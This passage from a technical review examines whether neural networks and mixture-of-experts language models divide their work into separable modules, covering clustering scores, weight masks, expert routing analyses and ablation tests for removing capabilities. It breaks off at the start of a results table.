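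Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable, so Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering. It computes $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the connections and uses them to give each neuron $k$ coordinates. Strongly connected neurons end up close together, and a standard algorithm then groups the neurons into $k$ clusters, with $k = 12$ in the main experiments.

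Filan and colleagues then shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered the network after each shuffle, to check whether the clustering depended on how training had arranged the weights or only on the mix of large and small weights. The table shows their results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits, with the n-cuts converted into shares. Pruning means removing 90 per cent of the weights during the last phase of training.

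| Training | Strength leaving a cluster, trained network | The same, shuffled weights | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Standard, pruned | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, pruned | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| L2 penalty, pruned | 69% | 72% | 3 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, pruned | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |

The difference from chance is reliable in most rows but small. Even in the most clusterable of these networks, more than two thirds of a typical cluster's connection strength led to other clusters. An earlier paper from the same project, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The last row shows why the comparison is necessary, since the shuffled networks looked far more modular than the trained ones even though they can't do anything useful. The L1 penalty pushes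 many weights to zero, and scattering the few strong ones at random probably left fragments that were easy to cut off.

The results also depended on the type of network and the number of clusters. After pruning, no small convolutional network was more clusterable than all of its shuffles. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but the margin was sometimes small. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffles. The results for pruned digit networks were much the same with 4, 7 or 10 clusters as with 12. With 2 clusters, no network was more clusterable than chance.

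Two further experiments cast doubt on the idea that clusters correspond to subjects. Filan and colleagues expected a network trained on two kinds of picture to divide more cleanly than a network trained on either alone. They mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines, and the n-cut fell between the values for networks trained on each dataset separately. The line pictures were highly artificial, so this is weak evidence. They also trained networks to memorise random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. Without dropout, the networks from all ten runs were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Those images had no subject matter to divide, so a clusterable network need not contain any meaningful division of labour.

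### Damaging the clusters

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters do anything distinctive. They split networks trained to classify digits or CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) into 16 clusters, and ImageNet networks into 32. They then silenced each cluster one layer at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from silencing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

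More clusters were unusually important than would be expected by chance, though the typical cluster often was not. In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, silencing a typical cluster found from the weights did roughly 1.5 times as much damage as silencing a random group. In a smaller network of the same family trained on CIFAR-10, it did only about half as much damage as silencing a random group.

For removal, it matters most whether the damage was selective. Hod and colleagues compared the loss of accuracy on the worst-hit class of images with the loss on the least-hit class. If a cluster served one class, this gap would be wide. In almost every condition it was no wider than expected by chance, and it was often narrower. In VGG-16 the typical gap was about a third smaller than for random groups. The clusters tended to matter to all classes at once.

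Hod and colleagues generated images designed to activate every neuron in a cluster, and in most networks this worked better for clusters than for random groups of neurons. This suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related visual features. A cluster that detects fur, for example, would help the network recognize cats, dogs and bears, so deleting it would make the network worse at recognizing all three without eliminating its ability to recognize any of them.

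Clusters based on the weights did about as well in these tests as clusters based on correlations between the neurons' activity. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, computed Q from the similarity between neurons instead of the weights between them. Some of their measures compared what the neurons respond to and others compared their effects on the output. The two kinds of measure grouped the neurons very differently. Removing a capability depends mainly on a group's effects on the output, while an auditor monitoring the group's activity also needs to know what activates it, so the two uses might require different groupings of the same neurons.

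### Starting from the function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, worked in the opposite direction. They chose a function and searched for the weights that perform it. Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Every weight $i$ gets an adjustable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping it, and training minimises

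$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

The first term is the error on the chosen function, and the second pushes the mask to discard every weight that isn't needed for the function. The surviving weights are sufficient for the function. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights, which tests whether they are also necessary.

In one experiment, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped heavily in the first and last layers but less in between, so the networks tended somewhat to use different weights for different functions. Csordás and colleagues thought the separation might still be too weak to prevent the two operations from interfering with each other.

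In another experiment, networks had to add one pair of numbers and then a different pair that arrived through separate inputs. One adder could have handled both pairs, but the networks learned two. When the researchers deleted the weights for the first pair from a recurrent network, accuracy on that pair fell to 2 per cent, while accuracy on the other stayed at about 100 per cent. In a feed-forward network, the figures were 20 and 94 per cent.

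These are clean functional modules, but the network can still add after one copy is deleted, much as the code expert in the invented six-expert model could still do arithmetic. The experiment used separate input neurons for the two pairs. All text enters a language model the same way, so language models may duplicate less.

A similar problem arose when Csordás and colleagues trained masks on easy mathematics problems and then tested the surviving weights on harder problems of the same type. Accuracy dropped, even though the same rules govern both, because the masks had removed weights that the network used only for the harder problems. A forget set of easy questions could likewise miss part of the capability it is meant to represent.

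The most encouraging result for removal came from CIFAR-10 classifiers. The researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten classes to remove the weights needed only for the tenth. Accuracy on the tenth class dropped sharply, and the other classes lost little. Without the weights specific to airplanes, for example, the networks tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

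Hod and colleagues found no such selectivity in clusters of neurons, but the results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues looked at single weights and used labels to find them. Their mask was also trained, and a mask trained on nine classes scores better if it makes the tenth a less likely answer, so part of the effect may come from suppressing that class instead of uncovering an existing module. Béna and Goodman note that a trained mask can extract a working sub-network even from random weights, though they confirmed that masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

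### How narrow the boundary has to be

Béna and Goodman's two-digit network shows how much can cross a boundary that scores well. For two equal, densely connected halves with a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between them,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1 - p}{1 + p}$$

The halves could show little or no specialisation at a Q of 0.35, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.18. With 100 neurons in each half, that $p$ gives nearly 1,800 connections in each direction, though the task only needs the halves to exchange one bit. Even at a Q of 0.49, about 100 connections remain in each direction. Q measures the proportion of connections that cross the boundary, and when the network has many connections, even a small proportion of them can carry a great deal of information.

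Q counts only direct connections, but signals can also pass through a network in several steps. In the two triangles joined by one connection, every node can reach every other within three steps. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes that structural modules become functional ones only if these longer paths also stay within the modules.

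In later experiments, Béna and Goodman found that specialisation was much weaker when both halves of the network received both digits. It then depended mainly on the size of the halves, which specialised when neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits on its own. The experts in a layer of an MoE model resemble this case because they all read the same hidden state. If the comparison holds, smaller experts should specialise more, as Dai and colleagues intended when they split their experts into smaller ones.

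Specialisation also changed while the network was running. If only one digit was visible, both halves began to represent it. When the halves exchanged a lot of information, their specialisation collapsed as soon as communication started. An auditor who knew what a module did at one step could not assume it would do the same a few steps later.

### Training for separation

Raising a network's modularity score is easy. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each neuron one of ten random tags unrelated to the digits, then strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. After normal training and pruning, only 48 per cent of a typical cluster's connection strength led out of it, down from 74 per cent, and the digit networks were just as accurate.

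Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, went further and rewarded separation throughout training. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four arbitrary blocks of equal size and measured

$$C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same block}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} W_{ij}^2}$$

the share of the squared weights that stay within a block. The training loss was the ordinary prediction error minus $\lambda C$. A small Transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every one of its components fully separated.

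Golechha and colleagues tested whether blocks specialise by running the networks with only one block switched on and then with only that block switched off. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, one block was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but blocks also specialised in a network trained without the reward. In Gemma, a small language model that they fine-tuned on chemistry questions, blocks hardly specialised in categories of chemistry with or without the reward, and the version trained with the reward performed worse.

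The reward made the blocks of the language model GPT-2 less interchangeable, which should make capabilities easier to remove. In the ordinary version, three or four of the blocks could each predict many of the test items alone. In the separated version, usually no more than one or two could, and for about 80 per cent of the items no single block was enough. However, the blocks did not correspond to any subject that the researchers tested.

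The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. A circuit here is what remains after an algorithm has removed every connection not needed to recognise one class of images. In CIFAR-10 classifiers, the circuits of ordinary networks had 61 per cent more parameters on average than those of separated ones. The connections between blocks made up less than 0.4 per cent of all parameters, so their loss alone cannot explain the difference. An auditor would have less to inspect, at least in small image networks, the only kind in which Golechha and colleagues measured circuits. They suggest that their blocks may be the wrong size to match tasks. Another likely reason for the mismatch is that the reward applied to individual weight matrices, so the network could still mix the blocks' signals elsewhere.

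### Functions that share neurons

A low modularity score can also mislead, because the network's abilities may still be separable. For example, a network might store one ability in the sum of two neurons' activity and another in the difference. Both neurons serve both abilities, so no division of the neurons can separate the abilities. But setting the sum to zero while keeping the difference unchanged would remove the first ability and leave the second intact.

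In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such hidden divisions. They learned a linear transformation of a network's activity that separates two functions into different sets of coordinates, called subspaces. Then they set one subspace to zero at every step and measured the damage to each function. They wanted a double dissociation, in which removing either subspace harms only the function assigned to it.

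The test case was a type of recurrent network that earlier researchers had judged non-modular. It had learned 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. On a dissociation index where zero means no separation, dividing the neurons between these two tasks scored 0.00. Rotating the coordinates before dividing them raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47.

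Saha and colleagues also separated grammar from meaning in language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their evidence is that sentences with similar grammar lie close together in one subspace and sentences with similar meaning lie close together in the other. They did not delete either subspace, so it is still unknown whether doing so would remove a capability from a language model. The coordinates assigned to neither function also contained some information relevant to the tasks, which could make such a removal incomplete.

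### What a high Q justifies

If a network scores well above shuffled versions of itself, training has probably arranged its weights into groups. Those groups are sensible first candidates for ablation, and Hod and colleagues recommend clustering for this kind of screening. A high Q also means a relatively small share of the connections crosses between groups. This helps an auditor record everything that one group passes to another, provided the number of crossing connections is also small.

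Deleting a group requires more evidence, because Q doesn't show which ability the group serves, whether the network has a second copy, or how much the rest of the network relies on the few connections that cross between groups. A second copy would also mislead an auditor, since someone watching only one of the two adders would have seen nothing while the other worked. A low Q doesn't prove that selective removal is impossible, because functions can share neurons and still be separable.

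In an MoE model, Q depends heavily on how one represents the hidden state as nodes. If each number in it is a single node, all the experts in a layer connect to the same nodes, and the graph shows almost no boundaries between them. If every expert has its own copy of those nodes, the experts share no connections within the layer, and Q is close to its maximum even before training. Neither graph includes which tokens the router sends to which expert, so one has to run the model on text to find out what an expert does.

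## Finding out what each expert responds to

Researchers usually find out what an expert does by running text of a known subject or language through the model and recording which experts the router picks for each token. They have done this with many open MoE models but disagree about the results. Some find experts that specialize in particular subjects or tasks, while others find that each expert holds a collection of unrelated material. A developer could delete a specialized expert with little side effect, but not one that holds unrelated material. The researchers disagree partly because they measure different things.

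### Counting which experts run

Suppose a sample of text contains a million tokens, of which 20,000 are Arabic. The router picks a certain expert for 62,500 tokens, including 5,000 of the Arabic ones. The expert therefore handles 25 per cent of the Arabic tokens but only 6.25 per cent of all tokens. The ratio of the two shares is its lift for Arabic:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{expert's share of Arabic tokens}}{\text{expert's share of all tokens}} = \frac{0.25}{0.0625} = 4$$

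A lift of 1 would mean that the router sends Arabic to this expert no more often than other text. The expert's lift of 4 is high, but only 8 per cent of the tokens it handles are Arabic. Even if it received every Arabic token, which would give a lift of 16, only 32 per cent of its tokens would be Arabic. A high lift shows that the router sends a subject to an expert more often than other text, but most of the tokens that expert handles may still be about other things.

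Jaccard overlap compares two sets of experts, such as those the router uses most for two subjects. It is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two sets of 8 experts share 4, they contain 12 different experts in total, so their overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. This is far above chance in a layer of 128 experts, where two random sets of 8 would overlap by about 0.03. But two random sets of 64 would also overlap by about 0.33, so the figure means little without the sizes of the sets. Some sets also overlap with nearly all the others. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) corrects for this when comparing the experts used for different classes of object in pictures. It compares each overlap with the two classes' average overlap with all the other classes.

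### Topics and tokens

Early analyses looked for experts that specialized in broad subjects. "Mixtral of Experts" (2024), which describes a model with eight experts per layer, reported no obvious link between experts and topics and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. "OpenMoE" also found that routing depended mostly on the token itself and little on context. However, "OLMoE" and the "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" reported experts that preferred particular domains.

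Some of the difference may come from differences in how the models were trained. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral's experts started as copies of one dense network, which would leave them more alike. They also think OpenMoE had too little training. They tested gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer, 4 of them active. In the first layer, the word "apple" activated much the same experts in everyday text as in text about programming, but in later layers it activated increasingly different ones.

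*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and computer code. A few experts had a high lift for one source, such as code from GitHub, but for most pairs of expert and source the lift was close to 1 or below it. If each source had its own experts, most of the values would have been near zero and a few very high. The result is good evidence against the idea that each source has its own experts, but weaker evidence against specialisation in general, because an expert in tables or quotations would receive tokens from all 16 sources.

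### Separate experts for languages and tasks

Languages give a clearer result. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, gave four models the same passages in English and 12 other languages. The router tended to use different experts for different languages in the early and late layers, but similar ones in the middle layers, especially for languages the model understood well. OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English, showed this pattern for only a few languages. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), which compares English, Chinese and Arabic, also reports that routing is most similar across languages in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues found a weaker, opposite pattern for mathematics and medicine, where routing differed most from that of general text in the middle layers.

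They then used a difference instead of a ratio to look for specialised experts. An expert counted as specialised in mathematics if its share of mathematical tokens exceeded its share of general tokens by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3 or higher, no expert in any of the four models specialised in both a language other than English and either mathematics or medicine.

This separation is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove a language or a subject, but the threshold is strict. An expert that handled 1 per cent of general tokens and 20 per cent of mathematical ones would still fail despite a lift of 20, because the difference between the two shares is only 0.19. In one later experiment, only 22 of the more than 3,500 experts in the middle layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B met the researchers' threshold for mathematics. If one expert in twenty were a language expert, only about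 one of those 22 would also be a language expert by chance.

The later experiment provides stronger evidence that the mathematics experts matter. Bandarkar and colleagues raised the router's scores for these experts while the models solved mathematics problems in ten languages other than English. Average accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.0 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 68.9 to 71.5 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. The same change in slightly different layers usually lowered accuracy. The experts identified in English therefore contribute to mathematics in other languages, though the models could solve most of the problems without this change.

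### Experts as specialists in small tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that an expert performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific documents. They consider broad subjects and single tokens both the wrong level for describing what an expert does.

The researchers first trained a simple classifier for each of 58 concepts to recognise the concept from the activity of one or a few neurons. One neuron was often enough in an MoE model but rarely in a dense one. The MoE models' advantage grew as the share of active experts fell. However, the researchers tested each expert only on the tokens the router had sent to it, which makes the task easier.

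They then labelled whole experts. Being picked does not mean that an expert did much, so they scored each token by the size of what the expert added to the hidden state:

$$\text{impact} = g_i(x) \, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives expert $i$ and $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert$ is the length of the expert's output. For each expert, they took the 20 passages with the highest peaks, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely at those peaks. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from this material. A second model then received the label and 20 new passages, ten where the expert was active and ten where others were, and had to tell them apart. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right passages without including wrong ones.

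Some labels were very specific. An expert in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to the administrative geography of Iran, and one in OLMoE completed the rules of role-playing games. Other labels were broader, such as patents and legal documents for an OLMoE expert.

To test whether the labels described real effects, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each contributed directly to the target word's score. In most cases the predicted expert came first, or at least in the top eight. In sentences written for other experts, the router left that expert out 80 per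 cent of the time.

These results show that the labels predict routing on new text. They are weaker evidence about each expert's influence on the output, since OLMoE runs eight experts per layer and an expert in the top eight may have contributed little. The test also attributes a contribution to each expert without switching any expert off, so it doesn't show whether the others could have produced the same word.

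Herbst and colleagues also measured how far each expert's preferred output words differed from the layer's average. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters, varying the number from 10 to 5,000, and in late layers the difference was largest with 5,000. They take this as evidence that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But merging clusters can never increase the measured difference between two distributions, so part of the gap is automatic, and even an expert that specialized in a broad subject would tend to score higher with finer clusters.

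### Routing follows the hidden state

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the router's mathematics. A router multiplies a token's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$ to obtain the experts' scores, so for any two tokens

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \le \lVert P \rVert \, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert$$

Here $\lVert P \rVert$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If two hidden states are close, their scores must be close too, so the router will usually pick similar experts. The paper proves a tighter version of this bound and confirms the pattern in five models. On this account, medical texts share experts because earlier layers have already given them similar hidden states, not because the router separately represents medicine.

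Two very different hidden states can produce similar scores, because the matrix reduces a long list of numbers to one score per expert. So although an unexpected expert is evidence that the hidden state is different, a familiar set of experts does not show that the content is familiar.

The account is compatible with specialised experts, despite the paper's title. It challenges the assumption that similarity between hidden states matches what people regard as the same subject. To test this, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition problems written by 60 different models and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the work. When different models had solved the same problem, these sets overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than when one model had solved different problems. Repeated solutions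 of one problem by one model overlapped much more. So which model wrote a solution seems to affect routing at least as much as which problem it solves. The 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because two random sets that each contained three quarters of the experts would overlap by the same amount.

They also found that routing can change once the model starts to answer. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon used almost identical experts while the model was reading them, but the patterns diverged as the model wrote its answer. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers barely affected how well the model predicted prompts, but made it much worse at predicting answers. A developer who records routing only on questions could miss experts that matter for the answers.

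### Several unrelated features in one expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue that experts specialise in several unrelated things at once. This extends the idea of superposition to whole experts. In superposition, a network stores several unrelated features in the same neurons. Text contains far more fine-grained subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert must take on many, and the question is whether those subjects resemble each other.

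Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what each expert responds to. These are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and many of the features respond to one recognisable thing. For each expert, the researchers chose the 20 features that best predicted when the router would pick it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

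If an expert served one coherent domain, they reasoned, its 20 features would fall into a single group. If features went to experts at random and the groups were equal in size, the expected number of groups would be

$$50 \left( 1 - \left( \frac{49}{50} \right)^{20} \right) \approx 16.6$$

The term in brackets is the probability that at least one of the 20 features falls into a given group. In the layers tested, the features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Both averages are about a third of the way from chance to a single domain. One expert responded both to a type of instruction in C programs and to herbs and spices.

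The result rules out experts devoted to one narrow topic, but the test is strict for broad domains. With only 50 groups covering all kinds of text, medicine could easily take up several, such as one for drugs and another for anatomy, so a purely medical expert would not necessarily score 1. If the groups differ in size, the figure for chance is also somewhat too high, and correcting it would make the experts look more random than they do here. The first problem understates how specialized the experts are and the second overstates it, but 11 groups is far from both 1 and the figure for chance.

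A test of descriptions gives more direct support. Lasy and colleagues described each expert using its 45 best features, then checked how well a language model could predict the expert's activity from the description. They ran the same test on Herbst and colleagues' method and on a list of the 100 tokens that most often went with each expert.

| Source of the description | F1 on gpt-oss-20b | F1 on OLMoE |
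|---|---|---|
| List of common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the highest impact (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 45 predictive features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues' scores above 0.8 came from an easier test than Lasy and colleagues'. Half of Herbst's passages were positive examples, so a scorer that always answered "active" would have reached 0.67. Only 15 per cent were positive in Lasy's test, where the same scorer would have reached 0.26. Labels based on an expert's peak activity were sometimes far too narrow, and they scored zero for 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts. Describing what an expert does when it is most active can evidently leave out much of what it does the rest of the time, and even the best descriptions here miss a good deal.

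### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues argue for two explanations but test neither directly. The first is interference. If an expert stores features for C programs and for spices in overlapping neurons, one set is nearly always inactive while the other is in use, because few passages contain both. Features for spices and for cooking methods often appear together, so if they shared neurons, they would interfere with each other and be harder to separate. Training should therefore push the router to combine material that rarely occurs together.

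One might also expect the opposite, because related subjects often need the same computation, and an expert that handled both could learn it once. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs that look alike or inputs that need similar processing, and they suggest the second possibility for further research.

The other explanation is load balancing. The balancing penalty measures how evenly the router uses the experts over a set of tokens, often those on a single device. If those tokens all come from one virology paper, using the experts evenly means spreading virology over all of them. If the next set comes from a cookery book, the router has to spread cookery the same way, so each expert ends up with some of both.

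Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe the effect mathematically by writing each hidden state in a batch as $h_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is what all the tokens have in common and $\xi_i$ is what sets each one apart. The router's scores are then $P\mu + P\xi_i$. If $P\mu$ raises some experts' scores more than others', those experts receive too many tokens throughout the batch, and the penalty pushes the router to change. The penalty is nearly minimal only when $P\mu$ adds about the same amount to every expert's score, which doesn't affect which experts the router picks. In a batch from a single virology paper, $\mu$ includes the subject, so the router learns to ignore it. In a mixed batch, virology can go to some experts and cookery to others while overall use remains even. The proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes small scores.

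In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. The main model had one MoE layer with 32 experts, four of them active at a time, so each language could have had four experts of its own. They measured specialisation by the share of each expert's language-specific tokens that came from that expert's most common language.

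Balancing how often each expert was used within a single sequence made the experts less specialised, almost in direct proportion to the strength of the balancing. When the balancing covered more sequences, up to 64, the models could use their experts evenly and still specialise clearly. The choice of balancing method mattered much less, and the result held in a model 35 times larger. A fixed assignment of four experts to each language, applied to the half of the tokens that were most clearly language-specific, gave better predictions than any router that learned its own assignments. Dividing the work by domain therefore didn't reduce performance here, but training failed to find the best division.

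This experiment confirms that narrow balancing weakens specialisation, but it does not show that the experts then collect unrelated features. Languages with different scripts are also much easier to separate than virology and medicine. We can't tell from the size of the training batch whether a given model was balanced narrowly, because the penalty may apply to a much smaller set of tokens within the batch.

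### What an expert receives and what it contributes

Measuring the experts' output leads to a more favourable conclusion. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the experts' combined output in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and no shared expert. Because that output is a weighted sum of the experts' individual outputs, they could calculate exactly how much each expert added to each feature. They counted an expert as dominant for a feature if it supplied at least 20 per cent of the contributions on average.

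More than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert. Different experts dominated almost entirely different features, with a median Jaccard overlap of about 0.0001. In layer 30, 86.7 per cent of one expert's features concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9 per cent of other experts' features. Another expert specialised in geometry, which accounted for 78.1 per cent of its features. But a third combined algorithms with exercise and health, much as Lasy and colleagues would predict.

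Lasy and colleagues looked for features of the hidden state that predict whether the router will pick an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues looked for features that the expert then helps to produce. An expert that contributes mainly to Java could still be picked for many other kinds of text. Load balancing makes this likely, because Java probably makes up well under the 6.25 per cent of training tokens that each expert would handle if use were even. The expert for algorithms and exercise, for example, most often received the words "the", "and" and "of". Deleting the Java expert would also remove whatever it contributes to other text, an effect that Zhuo and colleagues did not test. The studies also used different models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has four times as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, so it can divide its work more finely.

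The study fits the expectation that common material gets its own experts first. A language model sorted the 128 experts in layer 30 by their labels and put 28 under computing and 20 under mathematics and reasoning, while art appeared in only one label. Another 36 dealt with punctuation, document structure, languages, names and the like rather than subjects.

Results for single neurons help to reconcile the accounts. An expert can contain neurons that each respond to one thing, as Herbst and colleagues found, and still serve several subjects if different neurons respond to different subjects. Zhou and colleagues counted the neurons that were important for only one subject and calculated a version of lift for them. They called an expert enriched for a subject if it held significantly more of that subject's neurons than expected. Enriched experts made up 13 to 23 per cent of all experts but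 held 66 to 83 per cent of these neurons. On new text, their share of their own subject's traffic was also 4 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of other subjects' traffic. The router therefore sends more of a subject's text to certain experts, although those experts also contain neurons for other subjects.

Zhou and colleagues also found that which neurons matter most depends on the form of the task. Within the same subject, the most important neurons for multiple-choice questions and for written answers overlapped by only 35 per cent on average, compared with more than 60 per cent for two samples in the same form. A developer who used multiple-choice questions to locate virology in a model could miss much of what the model uses to write a laboratory protocol.

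### Paths through several layers

A single expert may be too small a unit to show what the model is doing. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, propose looking at a token's path, the sequence of top-ranked experts it passes through in successive layers. They found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the colon token followed visibly different paths depending on whether it appeared in Python code, before a list or explanation, or in times such as 10:30.

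They explain this by splitting the hidden state into two parts, only one of which affects the output of the router's matrix and so the choice of expert. In the middle layers, a token's language, identity and position are mostly in the part that has no effect, which agrees with Bandarkar's finding that languages share experts there. The part that affects the choice changes greatly from one layer to the next, so each layer sorts tokens by a different criterion, and a series of coarse choices adds up to a precise one. For instance, two tokens might share an expert in layer 8 because both are nouns, then go to different experts in layer 9 because only one concerns food.

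In layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues found that tokens that took the same path of experts often had related meanings, even in different languages. The English word "overseas" and two Chinese words for it shared a path, as did "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. These nine layers have 32 experts each, which allows about 35 trillion paths. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that ordinary MoE models concentrate their tokens in a small fraction of the possible paths, so the routes are far from random.

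The evidence that paths have clear meanings consists mostly of examples, but Ye and colleagues ran one broader comparison. They clustered tokens by each part of the hidden state, and automated scoring rated at least 95 per cent of the clusters as interpretable for both parts. Clusters based on the detectable part contained on average 4.3 different tokens out of ten, while those based on the other part mostly grouped repetitions of the same token. This supports the idea that routing reflects function more than wording, but it doesn't show that a path carries one capability.

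Paths are also harder to delete than experts. Suppose virology tokens pass through expert A and then expert D, cookery tokens through A and then C, and law tokens through B and then D. Deleting A would damage cookery, and deleting D would damage law. The developer could block the path from A to D, but the router would then send the virology tokens from A to C, and C might have learned enough to handle them.

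## Testing whether a group of experts carries one capability

Routing records and labels describe what an expert does, but only ablation can show whether the model could work without it. Switching off a group of experts is easy. It is harder to choose the group, find a fair comparison and decide how to score the damage.

### The test step by step

Salomone and colleagues used a procedure that would suit any MoE model:

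1. Run labelled text through the model and pick the experts with the highest lift for each subject. Write down what each group is supposed to do before switching anything off, because anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one that looks selective.
2. Mask the group in every layer, before the router picks its top $k$ experts.
3. Mask random groups of the same size and record how much damage they do.
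4. Measure the other abilities, as well as the one the group is supposed to carry, with the group masked.
5. Repeat the measurements on new text and with other metrics.

The order in step 2 matters. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picks two. Masking the first expert before the router chooses raises the second expert's share from 0.24 to 0.67 and brings in the third with a share of 0.24. If the researcher instead zeroes the first expert's output after the router chooses, only the second expert contributes, still with a share of 0.24. Masking before the choice imitates deletion, which also changes the surviving experts' weights, as *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) notes. Zeroing the output afterwards measures what an expert contributed when nothing replaces it.

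The test needs random groups for comparison because any large deletion does harm. When Zhou and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the expert neurons in six models, no model's score fell by more than 16 points on any of nine tests. But deleting a random quarter cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent. A developer who had deleted a supposed "coding group" of that size would have seen the ability disappear and might have concluded that those particular neurons were responsible for it.

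A single metric can also mislead. Deleting the neurons most important for medicine raised another model's score on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, from 14.6 to as much as 46.4 per cent. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and the deletion only changed which answer it favoured.

Salomone and colleagues called a group modular if it met two conditions:

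$$D_{\text{target}} > \mu_{\text{rand}} + 2\sigma_{\text{rand}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max D_{\text{other}} \le \tfrac{1}{3} D_{\text{target}}$$

$D_{\text{target}}$ is the damage to the group's own subject, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the damage to each other subject. $\mu_{\text{rand}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the damage that random groups do to the same subject. The first condition tests whether these particular experts matter, and the second tests whether the damage is selective. The researchers fixed the cut-off of one third before seeing the results.

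### Six groups in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues defined groups of 16 experts for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They measured damage as the rise in prediction error in nats. An increase of 0.69 nats means the model assigns the correct text half as much probability per token as before. For languages, they measured this on Wikipedia articles they had not used to choose the groups.

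They also applied a stricter version of the rule. They calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for each figure by resampling the test items many times. The low end of the interval for target damage had to exceed the limit set by random groups, and the high end for the worst side damage had to be less than a third of the low end for target damage.

| Group | Target damage | Limit from random groups | Worst side damage | Side ÷ target | Basic rule | Strict rule |
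|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
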